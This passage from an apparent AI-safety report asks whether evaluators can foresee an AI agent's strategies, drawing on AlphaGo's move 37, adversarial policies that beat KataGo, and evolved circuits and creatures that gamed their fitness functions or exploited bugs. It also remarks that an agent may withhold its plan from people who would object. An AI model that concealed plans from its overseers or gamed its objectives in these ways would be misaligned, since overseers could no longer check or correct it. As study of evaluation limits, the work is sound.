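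Shimony argues in *Vindication* that scepticism blocks inquiry if the mere possibility of unspecified biases undermines every test of a hypothesis. An evaluator who rejected every safety argument because the agent might do "something else" would have the same problem, since no evidence could change the verdict.

### Decisions under unawareness

Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, try to give "something else" more structure. They start with a person who knows of certain acts and certain consequences. A possible state of the world assigns one consequence to each act, so two acts and two consequences give four states. Adding a third consequence, "none of the above", makes nine states, five of which assign it to at least one act. If the person then discovers a new consequence, there are 16 states, and seven include "none of the above".

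A discovery can therefore increase the number of blanks. Whether the person feels more ignorant depends on how likely those states seem. In Karni and Vierø's model, the sense of ignorance can grow or shrink. Mapping the Earth reduced it, while discovering atoms and the structure of DNA raised new questions and increased it.

Under the rule in their earlier paper, someone who discovers new possibilities should lower the probabilities of all the old ones by the same proportion. For example, if they gave two possibilities 60% and 40%, and now give a third 20%, they should reduce the first two to 48% and 32%. Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule for new hypotheses also preserves the ratios between the old probabilities, but neither rule determines how much probability a new possibility should get.

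The 2014 paper deals with people who expect to discover new consequences, but a strategy is a kind of act, and Karni and Vierø leave the anticipation of new acts for future work. One of their examples of a new act is the artificial nuclear chain reaction. People knew about electricity and explosions long before they knew that nuclear fission could produce them. An evaluator of an AI agent may similarly know which outcomes to fear without knowing all the ways the agent could cause them.

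### Limits that hold for every strategy

An evaluator who can't list an agent's strategies may still be able to put limits on what those strategies can achieve. An agent can't get more energy out of a battery than the battery contains. An agent on Earth that sends a question to Mars must wait at least about six minutes for a reply, even when the planets are at their closest, because no signal travels faster than light. Salmon uses the conservation of angular momentum to dismiss Immanuel Velikovsky's *Worlds in Collision*, a book that attributed biblical miracles to astronomical events. Salmon finds Velikovsky's account utterly implausible because it conflicts with that law.

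Such a limit can be reliable even if the person who found it had the wrong theory. Sadi Carnot worked out the maximum efficiency of a heat engine in 1824 while thinking of heat as a fluid, and his limit still held after physicists abandoned that theory. This supports another common reply to Stanford, that parts of a theory can be right and survive when the rest is replaced. Carnot's reasoning also applies to air conditioners. If a room is at 20°C and the outside air is at 35°C, one joule of work can move at most about 19.5 joules of heat out of the room. A physicist who had never seen an air conditioner could apply this limit to any design.

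A true law is easy to misapply. Someone who knew only that energy is conserved might assume that one joule of electricity can remove at most one joule of heat. They would be wrong by a factor of almost 20, because an air conditioner moves heat instead of destroying it. A law may also limit a quantity that doesn't affect the outcome. No conservation law restricts how persuasive an email can be, and copying a stolen file takes hardly any energy. Physical limits are most useful when the outcome is itself a physical quantity, such as an amount of gold or heat.

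Exhaustive analysis can also establish limits in a closed domain. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that they had solved checkers and that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. An evaluator can therefore know, without listing an agent's strategies, that no agent, however intelligent, can beat a perfect defender. But the result covers only play within the rules, so the evaluator must also show that the agent can't affect anything except the board.

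### Deutsch on what people can understand

The physicist David Deutsch argues for a different kind of limit, on how far any other mind could surpass ours. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can come to understand anything that can be explained. His argument draws partly on the theory of computation. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can run any program that another computer can run. Deutsch thinks human minds are similarly universal, so another mind could outdo them only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with computers.

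If this is right, no machine could have methods that people are unable to understand under any explanation, the way chimpanzees are unable to understand many of ours. That would settle the question *Strong uncontainability* left open. But being able to carry out a computation may not be enough to understand it. The person in the previous section who did Deep Blue's calculations by hand could run the program without understanding chess. And an explanation that took a thousand years to follow would be of little use to an evaluator.

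Even if Deutsch is right, his argument mostly concerns whether people can understand an explanation once someone has found it. It implies that a patient teacher could get the medieval householder to understand the air conditioner. But an evaluator listing strategies in advance has no teacher and no blueprint to study. Deutsch himself insists that people can't predict the content of knowledge that nobody has created yet. He observes that people in 1900 hadn't conceived of the internet or nuclear power at all, so they didn't even consider them unlikely. His view is therefore compatible with ordinary cognitive uncontainability, and even gives a reason to expect it.

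Deutsch's argument could help people recognise a strategy in advance, but only if someone explains the strategy before the agent acts. An agent has a reason to explain its plan if it needs approval, and a reason to withhold the explanation if it expects people to object.

Even a correct explanation may not convince people in time. In 1881, as the French began work on the Panama Canal, the Cuban doctor Carlos Finlay proposed that mosquitoes carry yellow fever. Doctors could understand the idea, but most rejected it until Walter Reed's team confirmed it by experiment in 1900, more than a decade after the French canal company collapsed.

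## Move 37 and superhuman play in Go and chess

Everyone who plays Go knows all its rules, so a surprise in Go can't come from not knowing a fact, as it did in the mosquito example. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player who surrounds enemy stones removes them. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

The best-known surprise in Go came on 10 March 2016 in Seoul, in the second of five games between Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles, and AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind. At move 37, AlphaGo placed a black stone in a largely open area on the right side of the board. The move was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. Players usually do this to stones on the third line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it to one on the fourth line,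 which by conventional wisdom lets the opponent take too much territory along the side.

Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, first found the move odd and then beautiful. One player in *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread about the game, gave a second-hand report that a move, apparently this one, had made Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laugh. Lee thought for about 15 minutes before replying, and lost the game at move 211.

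The American Go E-Journal reported that the professional commentators couldn't tell who was ahead, although Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said AlphaGo's estimates had favoured it from about halfway through. The experts had trouble judging AlphaGo's plan even after much of it had been played.

Google wrote that AlphaGo's 4–1 victory surprised everyone, including its own team. They couldn't predict the winner because they didn't know which player was stronger.

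Accounts differ on how much move 37 mattered. Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Level Explainability*, write that it led to AlphaGo's victory. The computer scientist Kenneth Regan, in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, thinks it did not win the game analytically, and cites expert commentary that judged Lee to be ahead for several stretches afterwards. But he also asks who could check those opinions, since the strongest judge available was AlphaGo.

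Move 37 makes more sense as one step in a longer strategy. Kierulf (2016) explained the move in *AlphaGo Don't Care* on the day of the game. At move 15, AlphaGo had made a small threat that professionals usually save for much later, and never make without first extending along the bottom of the board. It added a stone at move 29, and the shoulder hit at move 37 then made the earlier stones work together. AlphaGo ended up with ten points of territory there.

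### How search can overrule a human prior

AlphaGo chose its moves by combining neural networks with a search, as Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. Its policy network estimated how likely a human expert was to play each legal move. DeepMind trained this network on 30 million positions from KGS, an internet Go server, and the network's top guess matched the expert's move in 57.0% of new positions. The value network estimated who would win from a given position. It learned from 30 million positions, each from a separate game that a version of the program had played against itself.

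To choose a move, AlphaGo ran a large number of simulations. Each one started from the current position and followed a line of play into the future. At every step it took the move *a* with the highest total of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a)

where *s* is the position. Q is the average result of the simulations that have already gone through that move. The second term is a bonus for moves that deserve more attention:

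u(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P is the policy network's estimate for the move, known as its prior. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move, N(s) is the number that have tried any move from that position, and c is a constant that sets how widely the program explores. At the end of each simulation, AlphaGo scored the position reached as the average of the value network's estimate and the result of a very fast playout to the end of the game. When time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

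A hypothetical position with two moves shows how the search can choose a move with a tiny prior. Let c be 5, and let values run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The expected move has a prior of 0.9999 and leads to an even game, so its value is 0. The odd move has a prior of 0.0001. Its real value is 0.1, which means a 55% chance of winning, but the search treats that value as 0 until it has tried the move.

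The expected move gets roughly the first 10,000 simulations. As they accumulate, its bonus shrinks and the odd move's bonus slowly grows. When the two bonuses meet at about 0.05, the search tries the odd move, finds the value of 0.1, and keeps going back to it. The odd move has the most visits after about 20,000 simulations, so AlphaGo plays it if the search stops later than that. A search that stops after 9,000 simulations has never tried the odd move.

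DeepMind also had a stronger policy network, improved through self-play, that beat the human-imitating one in more than 80% of their games. But AlphaGo played better when its search used the human-imitating network. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a more diverse set of promising moves. AlphaGo's priors therefore remained forecasts of human play, even though its moves often differed from them.

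*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) reasons that a very high estimated value must have overcome the move's very low prior. The fast playouts imitated human moves, so the high value probably came from the value network, and thus from self-play. A second AlphaGo, trained in the same way but with different random choices, might never have learned to value the move. Even the AlphaGo that played Lee might have missed it if the search had never tried it. One of the program's creators, quoted in the encyclopedia article *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*, said "we have no idea what moves it will come up with". This is roughly what one would expect from the copying argument.

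### What "1 in 10,000" measures

According to Google, move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. This figure only estimates how likely a human was to choose the move, though people often cite it as a measure of how alien the move was. A terrible move can have the same probability as a brilliant one. A low probability also doesn't mean that people couldn't conceive of the move, because anyone who knows the rules can point to every empty intersection on the board.

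The 1 in 10,000 figure is also less extreme than it sounds. With 36 stones already down, AlphaGo had 325 empty points to choose from. Random guessing would give each point about a 1 in 325 chance, roughly 30 times the probability the policy network gave move 37. That probability is low, but a typical Go position has many moves that no sensible player would make. If 200 points each had a 1 in 10,000 chance, a human would play one of them about one turn in fifty, or twice in a game where each player has 100 turns. Most of those moves would be blunders that nobody would remember.

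People looked up the prior probability of move 37 because the move had already astonished them. AlphaGo made about 500 moves in the match, and the most striking of them is likely to have a low prior probability.

The accuracy of such a small probability is also hard to verify. The network's 57.0% accuracy shows that its top-ranked moves often matched what people played, but it doesn't test the probabilities it gave to unlikely moves. To test those, someone would need to collect, for example, a million moves that the network had rated at 1 in 10,000 and see whether people had played about a hundred of them. The probability also describes players like those on the internet server that supplied the training games, and a top professional with an hour to think might choose differently.

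The best evidence against reading too much into the figure is Lee's move 78 in game 4, a surprising move that Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 chance. Lee went on to win the game. Google's record of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, puts AlphaGo's mistake at the next move. Because AlphaGo used the same priors when it simulated its opponent's moves, its selection rule may have led it to spend little time on a reply it considered so unlikely, which could explain the mistake.

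Move 37 is clear evidence that experts failed to predict an action, but much weaker evidence that they couldn't have listed the strategy. The move was a shoulder hit, a standard named technique, so it was a new instance of a known kind. We don't know whether a professional would have listed the longer plan, because nobody wrote such a list before the game.

### What experts made of it later

Six months after the match, DeepMind published detailed commentaries on all five games and on three that AlphaGo had played against itself. *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (Garlock, 2016) reported that Fan Hui wrote them with two top professionals, Zhou Ruiyang and Gu Li. The three players could also see AlphaGo's assessments from during the games. Fan called AlphaGo's ideas "both exciting and inspiring".

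Move 37 was one of several such surprises. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, his commentary on a self-play game, Fan assures readers that White's 20th move is not a misprint. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a game in which AlphaGo placed six stones along the second line from the edge. Go players have a proverb that there is only defeat on the second line, and these stones gained only four points of territory. But they kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo gradually weakened those groups and won.

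Baker and Fan write that most players would reject these moves in an instant. If so, players could see the moves but would have failed to recognize that they were good. That failure didn't last long, though. AlphaGo also revived an early corner invasion that textbooks disparaged, leaving out some exchanges from the standard sequence. At least one professional had already tried this in an official game. Kim Jiseok, a leading Korean player, used another of AlphaGo's unusual corner sequences in a tournament and won.

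KataGo, a strong open-source program that also learned by playing against itself, has since analyzed move 37. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have exchanged one more pair of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. This makes it unlikely that the move was an accident of AlphaGo's training. It is also some evidence that the move was good, but not proof, because programs built in similar ways can share mistakes. KataGo's later defeats showed that it has at least one serious weakness in common with many other Go programs.

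### How professional play changed

If AlphaGo and its successors had found good moves that people were overlooking, professionals should have improved once they could study them. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) looked for this improvement in more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after each human move and after the move it would have chosen. Each human move scored 100 minus the difference in percentage points. For example, if KataGo's move gave a 52% chance of winning and the human's gave 49%, the human move scored 97.

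Scores were nearly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. The researchers also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in their database had played before. That move should tend to come later as the database grows, but after 2016 it began to come earlier.

Before 2016, these novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by about 0.60, which cut the gap to 0.09.

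Tests by Shin and colleagues suggest that memorising the programs' favourite moves does not alone explain the professionals' improvement. When they removed the 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed improvement. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer match any earlier game, so memorised sequences no longer help. Players also responded better when their opponent had just departed from the program's recommended line. The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 computer-generated moves to the database, dated just before superhuman programs arrived, so that copying one of those moves would no longer count as novel.

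The study compares play before and after a single period, so it can't rule out every other cause. KataGo is also an imperfect measure of quality, because people who practise with such programs may pick up their habits, including bad ones, and score higher as a result. Still, the sudden improvement is hard to explain unless professionals, who knew the rules and had every reason to look for better moves, had been missing good options for decades.

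In the same data, the quality of the first ten moves seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then fallen again. Shin and colleagues suggest that players may have discovered better openings but failed to appreciate them, and gone back to worse ones. This is speculation about a small bump in a graph, but if it is right, the players could have listed the better strategies and still wrongly ruled them out.

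William Lee, who plays the team video game Dota 2, described much the same experience as the Go professionals after losing to the program OpenAI Five. He said that it did things nobody had seen before, and that players now mostly copied its style. According to Andrulis and colleagues, he wondered why they hadn't been doing it already. This is what one would expect from someone who had missed a strategy but easily saw its merits afterwards.

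### AlphaZero's chess ideas

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing any human games, so it could have developed ideas quite unlike human ones. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) tested how far it had in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, using probes, which are small models trained to detect a concept from a network's internal activity. If a probe can detect from that activity whether a king is exposed, for example, the network must contain the relevant information. The researchers probed for a broad range of human chess concepts and showed when in training, and where in the network, AlphaZero came to represent them. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, also analysed how AlphaZero played openings.

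The probing result shows a large overlap between AlphaZero's ideas and human ones. An agent that has never studied people may therefore still rediscover much of what they know, which should make its strategies easier to list. But a probe can find only the concepts that someone thought to look for, so the result doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas fall outside the overlap.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* compared how AlphaZero's network responds to 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. In one late layer, the network's internal activity varied in 8,269 independent directions for its own games and 7,857 for the human games, about 5% fewer. The paper treats this as a rough sign that AlphaZero's games contain something the human games lack. The gap doesn't mean that 5% of AlphaZero's concepts are new, since a concept need not correspond to a single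 direction.

They then extracted candidate concepts and kept those that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. To test these concepts, each of the four grandmasters tried to solve a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The correct solution was the move AlphaZero would have played. Each stage had four puzzles per concept. Three grandmasters were tested on three concepts, or 12 puzzles per stage, and the fourth on four concepts, or 16 puzzles per stage.

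| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The four players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 52. All four improved, but one improved by only a single puzzle. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's calculations.

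The individual puzzles are more informative than the totals. In one, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where Black could chase it away with a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen straight away. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so the detour was not the waste of time it appears to be. In one line, that weakness made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen. Players already knew about provoking a pawn in this way, but using it to prepare a queen sacrifice may have been new. After reading the calculations, the grandmaster called the bishop move clever, and went from solving none of the four puzzles on this concept to solving two.

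In a puzzle on another concept, a grandmaster considered AlphaZero's pawn advance but rejected it because Black could reply with a rook move. AlphaZero's analysis included the same reply but rated the rook as badly placed there. The researchers noticed that, in the final stage, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose a different one. In these cases, the experts had listed the move but failed to recognise that it was best.

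That is a mild case of the failure that defines strong uncontainability. The grandmasters had limited time, and they knew every rule that determined whether the move worked. Once they saw AlphaZero's main lines, they could generally understand why the move was good. An eleventh-century householder given a sketch of an air conditioner would need to learn some physics before understanding why it works.

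### Weak programs that beat KataGo

So far, the surprising moves have mostly come from the stronger player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that a much weaker player can also make them. They trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each program played many games against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network to predict its replies, so it didn't have to be good at Go to know what its opponent was likely to do.

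The first adversary got KataGo to end the game early. In Go, a player can pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in turn. When KataGo played without search, the adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The researchers blocked this trick by preventing KataGo from passing too soon, then trained a new adversary against the patched version. The new adversary learned a different attack. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it all at once. KataGo didn't seem to respond to the threat until it could no longer save the stones. This cyclic attack won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman level of search, and still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.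 Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

Both adversaries beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. Even the usual method of predicting a winner, comparing playing strength, failed. Judging the adversaries by their losses to amateurs would have given the wrong winner in 97 out of 100 games against KataGo.

KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself without learning to guard against the cyclic attack. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without retraining. Nobody had listed the strategy in advance, but people understood it easily once they saw it. Human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help, and they can readily teach a novice to defend against it.

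Once the attack was public, defenders knew exactly what to prepare for. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* KataGo's developer had already tried the first, which was to start a small share of its training games from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The resulting version never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the new version, the adversary's win rate went back up to 92%. That training took only 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence.

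For the second defence, they alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, usually in more than 95% of games, and then a new adversary learned to beat KataGo. The defence made it harder for an attacker trained with little computing power to win, but the last adversary still won 42% of its games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. They also trained an attacker from an earlier starting point, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power. It won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096.

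Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer. The new program played at about the level of the best humans and still lost 78% of its games to a cyclic attack. This ruled out the explanation that the older type of network caused the weakness by looking mostly at small patches of the board.

Tseng and colleagues describe 15 new adversaries, 14 of which used some form of the cyclic attack. The exception used a "gift attack", in which KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating an earlier position. The gift attack won 91% of games at a moderate level of search. An evaluator who had listed "cyclic attacks" after the first paper would have covered 14 of the 15 new adversaries.

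That figure makes coverage look better than it is, because 13 of the 15 adversaries started out as programs that already used the cyclic attack, and they kept using it. Only two began from an earlier program that didn't. One rediscovered the cyclic attack, and the other found the gift attack. Two cases are far too few for an estimate, but they suggest that coverage depends heavily on where the search begins.

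Listing a class of strategies protects an evaluator only if the defence works against the whole class. KataGo trained on many examples of the cyclic attack and still failed against new variants, which differ in details such as the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People who know about the attack can easily cope with all its variants.

### What a game with fixed rules leaves out

Go and chess are favourable settings for an evaluator. The rules are short and never change, every legal move is visible, and the worst that can happen is a lost game. Human experts have studied both games for centuries, yet they still overlooked good strategies. This is evidence for uncontainability in domains too large to search, even when the evaluator knows every rule.

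These games provide little evidence about strategies that depend on unknown facts of nature. The value of AlphaGo's moves depended only on rules that Lee knew, so with unlimited time he could have worked out whether move 37 was good. People can also test an idea in Go by playing it out as often as they like, which is a large part of how professionals learned from the programs. An evaluator who has to approve a plan before an agent carries it out in the world may not be able to test it this way.

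Even a Go match isn't quite a closed game. The early-passing trick worked because KataGo was using scoring rules for computer play, under which a few stray enemy stones can cancel a whole area of territory. Human players would normally agree that such stones were dead and remove them. The match in Seoul was also timed. Lee spent a quarter of an hour on his reply to move 37, and by the last quarter of the game he had to make each move within a minute. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* describes the move as a psychological blow to Lee and compares its effect to Kasparov's poor form against Deep Blue. AlphaGo's networks took only the board as input, not Lee's clock or his nerves, so AlphaGo can't have chosen the move for this effect, but the effect may have helped it win.

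## Evolved circuits and simulated creatures that surprised their designers

An evolutionary algorithm searches for good designs without understanding any of them. It starts with a population of candidate designs, often random ones, and gives each a fitness score. Designs with higher scores get more copies in the next generation. The algorithm makes small random changes to the copies, sometimes splices two designs together, scores the results, and repeats the process for hundreds or thousands of generations.

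This report treats such an algorithm as an agent and the engineer who runs it as the evaluator. The engineer is clearly more intelligent than the algorithm. But some of these algorithms worked on real electronics, where anything that affected a circuit's behaviour could also affect its score, whereas AlphaGo could only place stones.

### Thompson's tone detector

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, applied this method to a 10 by 10 corner of cells on a reconfigurable chip. Software could rewrite what each cell did and which neighbours it took signals from. The circuit received a tone of either 1 kHz or 10 kHz and had to output a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

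This would be easy with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock or other part for timing the input. Each cell responds in less than 5 billionths of a second, and one cycle of the slower tone lasts more than 200,000 times as long. Thompson writes that many people thought the task would be impossible.

A string of 1,800 bits described each candidate circuit, so the number of possible circuits has 542 digits. The algorithm kept a population of 50 and tested each circuit on the real chip for about five seconds. The 5,000 generations required roughly 250,000 tests and took two to three weeks. The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever the tone. By generation 220 the best circuit was mostly copying its input, and at generation 2,550 it was producing waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer. The last visible errors disappeared at around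 generation 4,100.

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held their outputs constant, one cell after another, and kept each change that did no harm. This left 32 cells whose outputs he couldn't hold constant without making the circuit worse. Some of them had no connected path to the circuit's output, so according to the circuit diagram they could not affect it. Holding one of these cells constant badly disrupted the circuit, even though no other cell used its result. Thompson suggested that such cells might influence their neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

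Thompson and a colleague later worked out part of the answer. The unconnected cells lay beside or along signal paths where tiny delays mattered, and interfering with the cells had much the same effect as changing those delays in a simulation. They could not explain the central timing mechanism. While the input was high, every part of the circuit they could check stopped switching. Yet within 200 billionths of a second of the input going low, the circuit responded correctly to how long the input had been high. Their best guess was that some unidentified part of the chip slowly gained or lost charge while the input was high. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips did the task.

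This comes close to strong uncontainability. An engineer given the finished design beforehand would have seen no reason in the diagram for some of the cells to matter, and the circuit would have failed in simulation. Even after testing the working circuit at length, the two researchers couldn't fully explain it. They could still put some limits on its behaviour. Each time the input went high, the circuit returned to the same stable logic state, so they judged it very unlikely to start misbehaving after a long period of normal operation.

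Thompson expected the circuit to be strange. He had dropped the usual design rules so that evolution could use the physical behaviour of the silicon. He could have listed "uses analogue effects that digital designers avoid" in advance, but not which effects the circuit would use or how it would use them.

The circuit was also less fragile than its reputation suggests. It worked perfectly across the 10°C range in which the population had evolved. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output for one of the tones began to flicker. When he moved the circuit to a different part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%, but another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there. A further 100 generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

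The manufacturer soon discontinued the chip. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) argue in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* that this halted the research, because later chips came without public documentation of their configuration files. Experiments resumed after outsiders worked out the format for one modern chip. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a new evolved tone detector, so Thompson's success was not limited to one 1990s device. Whitley and colleagues also loaded the same hand-made oscillator onto four supposedly identical modern chips, and it ran at frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6%. A search can use differences like these, which an engineer can't learn from the manufacturer's manual alone.

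### The oscillators and the radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a similar experiment with individual transistors. Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady repeating signal. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor and a resistor, but large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so he wanted to avoid them. The algorithm could connect ten transistors in any arrangement through a board of programmable switches.

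The fitness function was

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

where *a* is the average amplitude (strength) of the output, *f* is its average frequency and *k* is a constant. The lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings, taken over 2 milliseconds, supply f_min and f_max. If the average frequency was 60 Hz or lower, the circuit scored only *a*.

The first term gives credit for any strong output, even amplified noise. Layzell included it because ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so preliminary runs that rewarded only real oscillation gave the algorithm no partial successes to improve. The second term rewards a frequency that is close to the target and stays steady for 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles of the target signal. Neither term depends on where the signal comes from. A stray signal averaging 20 kHz, with readings between 18 and 22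 kHz, would earn about 65% of the points available for frequency.

Ten of the 20 runs produced the oscillators Layzell wanted, within 1% of the target frequency and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell call them the first oscillators evolved directly in hardware to reach their target frequency. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their outputs were weak and their frequencies fluctuated rapidly. They seemed to be amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. The circuit board's metal tracks served as an aerial.

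The popular version of the story, in which researchers asked for an oscillator and evolution built a radio instead, omits the ten successful runs and the rule that rewarded amplified noise. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) includes the rule, which makes the result easier to understand. An algorithm that selects for amplifiers in a room full of radio signals may well produce something that amplifies those signals.

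Layzell had anticipated one stray signal, but not the one the radio picked up. Mains electricity in Britain produces a hum at 50 Hz, and he chose the 60 Hz cutoff so that this hum wouldn't register as oscillation. The entry "picks up stray signals from the laboratory" would have covered both signals, so the radio was arguably a new instance of a known class. The aerial would have been harder to foresee, since nobody had set out to put one on the board.

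The successful oscillators are in some ways more puzzling than the radios. When the researchers replaced the transistors in a typical one with nominally identical transistors, its frequency changed by as much as 30%. They also simulated the circuits with all the stray capacitance they expected in the real ones, and the simulated circuits didn't oscillate. As with Thompson's circuit, the obvious advance check would have rejected a working design.

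Other evolved circuits depended on the equipment around them. In earlier experiments, Layzell found some that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them, because it had been providing a path to zero volts. He confirmed this with a simulation in which a resistance represented the oscilloscope, and the simulated circuit worked.

Some oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. When the researchers loaded the same design onto the board again, it worked whether the iron was on or off. It failed if they set the switches in a different order from the original. Bird and Layzell suspected that the circuit needed some starting condition, such as a stored charge, that only the original order produced. Unplugging the iron had apparently disturbed the circuit through the power supply.

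### Simulation and physical hardware

Bird and Layzell's main argument is that simulations include only the features of the environment that experimenters think are relevant. To simulate a robot's sensors, an experimenter has to specify how each feature affects them, and simulating every feature would take far too much computing power. A simulation of Layzell's experiment would have left out the radio waves from nearby computers that were present around the real board, so no simulated circuit could have evolved to receive them.

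A year later, in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots*, Bird, Layzell and colleagues compared a system's basic parts to the letters of an alphabet. A search inside a simulation can combine the given letters into new words, some of which may be surprising. Physical hardware can also supply new letters. This is close to the distinction between missing a strategy that combines known regularities and missing one that uses an unknown regularity.

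This argument matters to anyone who tests an agent in a simulation before letting it act in the world, because the agent's behaviour there can't reveal strategies that depend on something the simulation lacks. An evaluator could list every strategy that appeared in a million simulated runs, and the list would still omit the radio if the simulation didn't model radio signals.

But devices that construct new senses for themselves appear to be rare. Bird and Layzell knew of only one earlier example, which the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. Pask placed electrodes in a solution of iron sulphate, where threads of metallic iron grew along the paths that carried the most current. He rewarded useful behaviour by supplying more current, which allowed more growth. In about half a day he trained one of these devices to tell a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone, though he had not given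 it a part for detecting sound.

### A collection of anecdotes

Agents confined to simulations have also surprised their designers. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for anecdotes on mailing lists for researchers who work with evolutionary algorithms. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes in four categories, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. They define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from what the experimenter expected based on intuition, past experience or theory.

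In the first category, the fitness function rewards something other than what its author wanted. A researcher named Krcah tried to evolve simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced tall towers that scored well without moving. To prevent this, he instead scored the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. The algorithm again substituted height for jumping, producing creatures with a heavy head on top of a long pole. They toppled headfirst and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which earned nearly ten times the score of earlier jumpers.

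Some evolved programs surprised their designers by exploiting bugs. In 1997, students in a course at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One evolved player won many games by immediately requesting a move at an enormous distance. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed. Memory plays no part in the formal game of tic-tac-toe, but it mattered in a game against an actual opponent because the programs ran on computers with a limited amount of it.

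The third category consists of legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations. One team wanted a six-legged robot to keep walking after damage, so they evolved a large variety of gaits in simulation. The algorithm searched for the fastest gait for each combination of how much of the time each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that the robot couldn't walk if none of its feet ever touched the ground, but the algorithm found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. The team was wrong about what was possible because a leg can touch the ground without its foot doing so.

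The last category is convergence with biology. Tom Ray's Tierra, created in 1990, was a computer world in which small programs copied themselves and competed for space. Ray expected to spend years adjusting it before anything interesting happened. The first time it ran without crashing, it produced parasites, short programs that had lost the code for copying themselves and used a neighbour's instead. Other programs evolved immunity, and some evolved to exploit the parasites. A biologist listing what might evolve in Tierra could well have included parasites, so part of the surprise was how soon they appeared.

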